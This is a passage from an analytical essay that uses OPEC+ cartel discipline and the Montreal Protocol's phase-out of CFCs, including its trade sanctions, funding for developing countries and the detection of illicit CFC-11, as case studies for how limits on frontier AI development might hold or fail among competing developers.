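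American crude output fell by about 1 million barrels a day between the spring of 2015 and the autumn of 2016, but the companies that survived had cut their costs and could start drilling again as soon as the price recovered. The National (2026), citing the International Energy Agency, reports that by 2026 US oil output was more than 8 million barrels a day higher than in 2015. Low prices had slowed the producers outside OPEC but not driven them out of business, and had cost OPEC's governments a great deal of revenue.

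In December 2016 OPEC persuaded Russia and ten other outside producers to cut output alongside it, forming the wider group OPEC+. The group's members produced about 53% of the world's crude at the time. Russia had been able to benefit from OPEC's cuts without making its own, but Saudi Arabia had shown that it would no longer cut alone. The second stability condition assumes that the cartel continues whether or not the outsider joins. If the alternative to joining is a price war, an outsider may gain by joining.

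Russia tested this in March 2020. The Covid-19 pandemic was sharply reducing demand for oil, and Saudi Arabia wanted deeper production cuts. Russia refused, and within days Saudi Arabia lowered its prices and prepared to pump much more oil. About a month later, both countries joined in the group's largest production cut ever, 9.7 million barrels a day. Because the price war and the pandemic happened together, nobody can say how much of Russia's change of mind was due to Saudi retaliation.

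*Saudi Russia oil war game theory masterstroke*, a commentary from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, suggested at the time that the threat of low oil prices could make even the United States join the producers limiting output. The United States did not join. The oil regulator in Texas considered compulsory cuts but dropped the idea, and American companies could not agree on cuts among themselves without antitrust risk, which AI labs also face. The companies' output still fell by more than 2 million barrels a day because many wells were losing money, and it recovered when prices did.

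### Why restraint lasted

OPEC owes much of its survival to having one very large member with very low costs. Saudi Arabia can produce oil for a few dollars a barrel, so it still makes money on each barrel when the price is too low for many rivals. It also has more to gain from a high price than a small exporter, and more to lose if the cartel collapses. In 2025 it produced 9.3 million barrels a day and could have produced 11.6 million, by the EIA's estimate. Holding back those 2.3 million barrels a day is the largest contribution to the group's restraint, and Saudi Arabia can punish anyone who breaks that restraint by putting the idle oil on the market.

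The group also has a committee of ministers that reviews members' output, and countries that have produced too much are supposed to compensate with deeper cuts later. In November 2025 eight members promised to make up for everything they had overproduced since January 2024, according to Rigzone's *OPEC+ Reaffirms Decision to Pause Production Hikes* (2025). The promise covered almost two years of excess, which suggests that members overproduce faster than they compensate. Connelly (2026), in *What Does the UAE's Departure Mean for OPEC+?*, calls Iraq a "chronic offender". Iran, Libya and Venezuela have been exempt from quotas for years.

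OPEC+ has survived by tolerating a good deal of cheating by its members, which it can do because a little extra oil lowers the price only a little. It has not solved the problem of competition from producers outside the group. Connelly sees little reason for new producers such as Guyana and Namibia to join, since they depend on foreign oil companies that dislike output limits and want to sell their oil before demand declines. In April 2025 OPEC+ began to reverse its cuts to win back customers it had lost to producers in the United States, Canada and Guyana, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *OPEC+ reaffirms planned pause on oil output hikes until March* (2025). The cuts had also been supporting the price those competitors received.

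### A member leaves in 2026

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), which had the third-largest production capacity in OPEC, left both OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026 after almost sixty years as an OPEC member. It had spent heavily on new capacity that it could not use under its quota. Connelly reports that the UAE used only 66% of its capacity in 2025, compared with 77% for Saudi Arabia and 84% for Kuwait. But the EIA's capacity estimates put the figures at about 81% for the UAE and 80% for Saudi Arabia, so whether the UAE's quota was unfairly low depends on whose estimate is right.

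The UAE chose a good moment to leave OPEC. The American and Israeli war with Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which most Gulf oil passes, and Brent crude, the international benchmark, was above $111 a barrel when the UAE announced its decision (Khaleej Times' *UAE's Opec exit signals a decisive move toward production flexibility* (2026)). A member normally has to worry that leaving will bring the price down, but in 2026 the war was keeping oil off the market whatever the UAE did, and the UAE had a pipeline that bypassed the strait.

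In September the UAE produced 3.9 million barrels of oil a day, 470,000 more than its old OPEC quota would have allowed, according to Reuters' *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC*. The state oil company disputes the data. At $90 a barrel, the extra oil is worth about $42 million a day. Analysts disagree about whether leaving OPEC was the reason for the increase. One told Reuters that it clearly helped, while another gave more credit to the UAE's willingness to risk shipping oil during the war.

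The EIA calculates that without the UAE, OPEC+ countries would have produced about 42% of the world's crude in 2025 instead of 46%. OPEC+ had hired consultants to assess how much each member could produce, so that it could base its 2027 quotas on the findings. The consultants put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that Iraq says this is too low and has warned that it may also leave if its quota is not raised. Kazakhstan disputes its figure too.

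Outside assessment doesn't end disputes over members' capacity, because so much money depends on the result. Iraq's current quota of 4.43 million barrels a day is about 90% of the consultants' figure for its capacity. If that ratio stayed the same, every 100,000 barrels a day added to the figure would let Iraq sell another 90,000 a day, worth about $3 billion a year at $90 a barrel.

OPEC+ ended its 29 November meeting without setting quotas for 2027. It may not settle them until June, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns* (2026), and delegates said the current targets would remain until the end of March. Many of those targets now have little effect. Russia's is 9.95 million barrels a day, but it produced only 8.67 million in October, according to Reuters' *OPEC+ Oil Production Rises in October, Nearing Pre-Iran War Rates* (2026). The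 Iran war has also kept most Gulf producers below their targets.

OPEC+ will face a harder test if Gulf exports recover. The Business Times' *Oil continues slump amid equities decline, seasonal trading dip* (2026) reports that Brent was just below $92 on 4 December and that the bank Macquarie expects supply to exceed demand by about 3 million barrels a day in 2027. To prevent a surplus of that size, OPEC+ would have to make real cuts while holding a smaller share of the market, and a former member would be free to offset part of those cuts by producing more.

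### Where the comparison with AI fails

OPEC restrains output for profit, at its customers' expense, whereas a limit on AI development is meant to avoid a harm that outsiders would share. An oil producer outside OPEC, such as Guyana, benefits from the members' restraint and doesn't want it to end, but it loses nothing by not contributing unless the cartel breaks down. An AI developer outside a limit may gain customers while increasing the risk of a catastrophe that would harm it too. If it believes in that risk, it has a reason to accept the limit that an outside oil producer doesn't have for joining OPEC.

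Because the harm is shared, outsiders are also more dangerous in AI than in oil. When the UAE pumps another 470,000 barrels a day, it undoes a small part of what OPEC+ has achieved. A single reckless AI developer could cause the whole catastrophe that the others had slowed down to prevent. A limit on 42% of frontier AI development might therefore do little for safety, even though a cartel with 42% of the oil market can still raise the price.

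Retaliation is also less useful to AI labs. Saudi Arabia punished its rivals with cheap oil, which cost them money but did no physical damage. An AI lab that punished a cheat by racing would add to the danger it wanted to avoid, and the cheat might doubt that the lab would carry out the threat. Saudi Arabia could also raise output again after four years of cuts, with its oil still in the ground and its wells ready to produce. A lab that resumes after a long pause still has its chips and staff, but it can't recover the time its rivals have spent improving their models.

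Oil producers and AI labs may respond to a rival's restraint in opposite ways. In the five-firm example, three firms cut their output by 15 units and the other two add 10, which offsets two-thirds of the cut. In Gan's model of three American labs, when one lab slows down, the other two do too, because they have less to fear from a slower rival. Labs that see a rival's pause as a chance to take its customers would behave more like oil producers. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short to show which response is more likely.

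## The American ban on CFC sprays and the ozone treaty

The countries that restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) eventually brought every other country under limits, which OPEC has never done with most outside producers. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans while its main competitors went on using them. A treaty signed in Montreal nine years later now binds every country.

CFCs are cheap, non-toxic compounds that manufacturers used to cool refrigerators, blow bubbles into foam, clean electronics and push the contents out of spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine is a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Nobody had yet observed any such loss.

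### The 1978 ban

Spray cans accounted for more than half of American CFC use in the mid-1970s. Some companies stopped using CFCs before the government acted. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using them, and that other large firms followed. In March 1978 three federal agencies banned CFC propellants in all but essential products. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later reported in the Federal Register (1993) that the ban had cut CFC use in sprays by about 95%. Manufacturers could comply fairly cheaply by switching to butane or hand pumps.

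Sweden had acted two months earlier, and Canada, Norway and Denmark soon followed with their own bans, according to Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018). The larger European producers did much less. In 1980 the European Community told its members to cut CFC use in sprays by 30% from the 1976 level and to add no production capacity. Use had already fallen by nearly that much, and European factories had enough idle capacity to increase production under the cap. Japan took similar steps.

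The American share of world output of the two main CFCs fell from nearly half in the mid-1970s to under a third by 1985, and the European Community became the largest producer. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the global market because of the ban. DuPont, the largest of them, lost a third of its CFC business, according to Smith (1998).

American CFC producers lost market share chiefly because their home market shrank. Most of the lost business did not go to Europe, because CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price and factories mainly supplied customers nearby. DuPont could still sell CFCs to spray-can makers abroad. But American factories had far more capacity than they needed, which kept prices and profits low for years.

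World CFC production stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983. By 1986 it had returned to its mid-1970s level, as DuPont acknowledged that September, because refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam were growing. Restricting one use of CFCs in a few countries had held back world production for about ten years.

### Why DuPont changed sides

In 1980 the EPA proposed extending its rules to other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped found an industry group to fight the proposal, and argued that any further limits should be international. The pressure soon eased as new scientific reports predicted an ozone loss of only 2–4%, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

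In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of a treaty to limit CFC emissions worldwide. It argued that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective", partly because controls raised questions of fairness in trade. It also said that companies could bring substitutes to market in about five years if they had a reason to.

One explanation for this change is that DuPont wanted its rivals to face the same rules. EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating, and DuPont's environmental manager thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. The company was therefore choosing between a limit on American producers alone, which it had already operated under, and a limit on all producers. Maxwell and Briscoe report that its support for the treaty depended on assurances from American officials that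 no provision would give European producers an advantage.

Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on the profits that DuPont expected from substitutes. CFCs had become a commodity with poor margins. The substitutes were harder to make, so there would be fewer competitors, and the industry expected them to sell for five to ten times as much. Nobody would pay that while CFCs were legal, but most customers could afford the difference once CFCs were banned. If a $500 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price adds $9. European producers suspected in 1986 that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and was trying to use the treaty to exploit it.

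DuPont doesn't seem to have rushed to exploit a head start before 1988. Smith finds that until then it spent less than half as much on substitutes, relative to sales, as it typically spent on research. It wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. In early March 1988 its chairman was still refusing to stop making CFCs. Three weeks later, after an international panel found that ozone had already declined over populated areas, the company announced it would phase out CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

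Equal treatment therefore seems to explain DuPont's decision in 1986 better than the prospect of selling substitutes, though that prospect made the decision easier. Selling substitutes explains more of what DuPont did once the treaty had ensured a market for them. The company invested more than $500 million in alternatives, and in 1991 its executives urged the EPA to speed up the phase-out.

### How the treaty dealt with outsiders

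More than 20 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They agreed to cut production and imports of the main CFCs to half the 1986 levels by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

The 1986 baseline penalised countries that had acted early. Suppose two countries each used 100 units of CFCs in the 1970s, half of them in sprays. One banned sprays before 1986, so its baseline is 50 and it must get down to 25 by using less in refrigeration, foam and solvents. The other has a baseline of 100 and can reach its target of 50 by giving up sprays alone. The United States accepted roughly the first country's position in return for limits that also bound its competitors.

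The treaty would take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. A country could therefore sign without worrying that the treaty would bind only it and a few others.

From 1 January 1990, members also had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, according to the text in UNEP's *Article 4*. Later restrictions covered exports to non-members and trade in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. The original treaty, reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), let members exempt a non-member from the trade ban if it met the same limits and reported its data.

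Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that these trade restrictions made countries want to join. Threats to restrict trade are often empty, because carrying them out also hurts the country that made them. But if members had kept buying from non-members, CFC production would have moved abroad. Banning that trade would protect members' own industries as well as the ozone layer, so non-members had reason to believe the threat. In Barrett's account, the threat was enough, and members never had to carry it out.

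The pressure on outsiders grows as more countries join. Suppose ten countries trade with one another. Each loses 6, on balance, by limiting its own CFCs, and 2 for each trading partner it loses. A country that stays out loses its trade with the members, while one that joins loses the 6 and its trade with the remaining outsiders.

| Members among the other nine countries | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining |
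|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 |

A country does better by joining the treaty once seven others have joined, but better by staying out if fewer than six have, so a treaty that started small might never grow. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, finds that a credible threat of sanctions may sustain full cooperation if the treaty also sets a minimum level of participation. An oil producer outside OPEC, by contrast, gains more from staying out as the cartel grows.

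The effect of the threat is hard to measure because nobody carried it out. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022) report in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* that countries ratified amendments to the Protocol faster when they had liberalised their trade. That fits Barrett's argument, although countries that open their markets may be keener on treaties in general.

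### What China and India asked for

The 1987 treaty gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, provided they used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and similar chemicals per person a year. This was a generous allowance for China and India, which had about 2 billion people between them in 1990 and so could have used up to 600,000 tonnes a year without losing the extra ten years. The whole world used about 1.16 million tonnes of ozone-depleting substances in 1986, weighted by the damage they do, according to Down To Earth's *The road ahead*.

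Neither country signed. Both had large home markets to supply, so the threat of a trade ban presumably worried them less, and both were planning to make many more refrigerators. Their governments pointed out that industrial countries had caused the problem, since those countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs. Both governments wanted money for the transition and access to the substitutes, which a few Western companies controlled.

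The treaty's members met in London in June 1990 to settle this, and also agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. They set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. India had sought $1 billion, according to The Hindu, but the rich countries offered $240 million for the first three years. A third of that depended on China and India joining the treaty.

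India also wanted companies to be obliged to share their technology. Instead, members promised to take "every practicable step" to make substitutes available on fair terms, as India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, told the Rajya Sabha (1990), the upper house of parliament. DuPont and the other producers therefore kept control of their patents. But the London amendment acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the money and technology they received. It also included a weak form of release clause, which let a country that had not received enough ask the members to consider its case before they began any action against it.

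China announced during the meeting that it would recommend joining, and Gandhi did the same the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the treaty's success to this bargain over money and technology. The trade measures alone had not brought in the two largest developing countries.

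Some Indians thought their country had agreed to the treaty for too little money. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* put the cost of India's programme at $1.6 billion, compared with the $24 million the Fund had approved in four years. But the Fund kept paying. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, and in November 2026 the members agreed on another $695 million for 2027–29, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026).

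### The CFC-11 emissions from eastern China

Governments report their own CFC production to the treaty's secretariat. According to those reports, production for the uses that the treaty controls had ended worldwide by the start of 2010. Scientists could check this without entering factories, because escaped CFCs mix through the atmosphere and stay there for decades. Natural processes destroy roughly 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year. If the amount in the air falls by only 30,000 tonnes in a year, about 70,000 tonnes must have escaped during that year. Some gas always leaks from old foam and refrigeration equipment, but those leaks should shrink over time.

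By 2013 the concentration of CFC-11 was falling more slowly than before. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), announced that emissions had risen and that somebody was probably making the gas again. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced part of the rise to China, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan that pick up polluted air from China, and worked out from wind records where the CFC-11 had come from. The table gives estimates from NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021).

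| Period | World emissions of CFC-11, tonnes a year | Eastern China, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| Mid-2010s | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

Each world figure could be off by 10,000 tonnes, but two independent networks recorded the same slowdown and recovery. China cracked down on illegal production after the findings, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise of a Climate Super-Pollutant*. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the later fall in world emissions. Nobody has identified where the rest of the fall came from, because too few stations are close enough to other industrial regions. The treaty's members were still discussing how to expand regional monitoring in July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*.

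Publicity worked here partly because the Chinese government had little reason to defend the violation. Some evidence suggests that the gas went into insulating foam, and there is no sign that Beijing had ordered anyone to make it. A government that was deliberately breaking the treaty would have been harder to persuade. Victor reviewed the treaty's record and concluded that the treaty's own enforcement procedure could deal with only relatively minor violations.

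The emissions had also been rising for about five years before scientists announced the increase. In Gan's model of a pause in AI development by the United States and China, inspectors have at most 12 months to discover a secret programme. The ozone layer could tolerate the longer wait, since NOAA expects the whole episode to add less than 2.5% to the ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere, provided the reductions last.

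Measuring emissions doesn't help much when the treaty permits them. Its members exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that production would decline. Instead, this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% escapes, according to a study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years.

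### Why ozone was an easier case

A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and were also best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market as it closed the old one. Among the companies, small producers that could not make the new chemicals lost the most, and many of these were in developing countries. Users paid more, but the cost was spread over millions of refrigerators and air conditioners, so few users had much reason to oppose the treaty.

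Cutting CFCs was also worthwhile for some countries whatever the others did. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that the expected benefits, mainly fewer skin cancers, exceeded the costs for most countries and even supported influential countries acting alone. Unlike a developer that holds back alone in the two-developer example, the United States could gain from its own limit. It still had good reason to want other countries in the treaty, because their emissions also thinned the ozone over America.

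Barrett agrees that the starting conditions were unusually favourable, but thinks protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. In 1986, substitutes for many uses were still years from the market, European producers wanted room to keep growing, and China and India had made no commitments.
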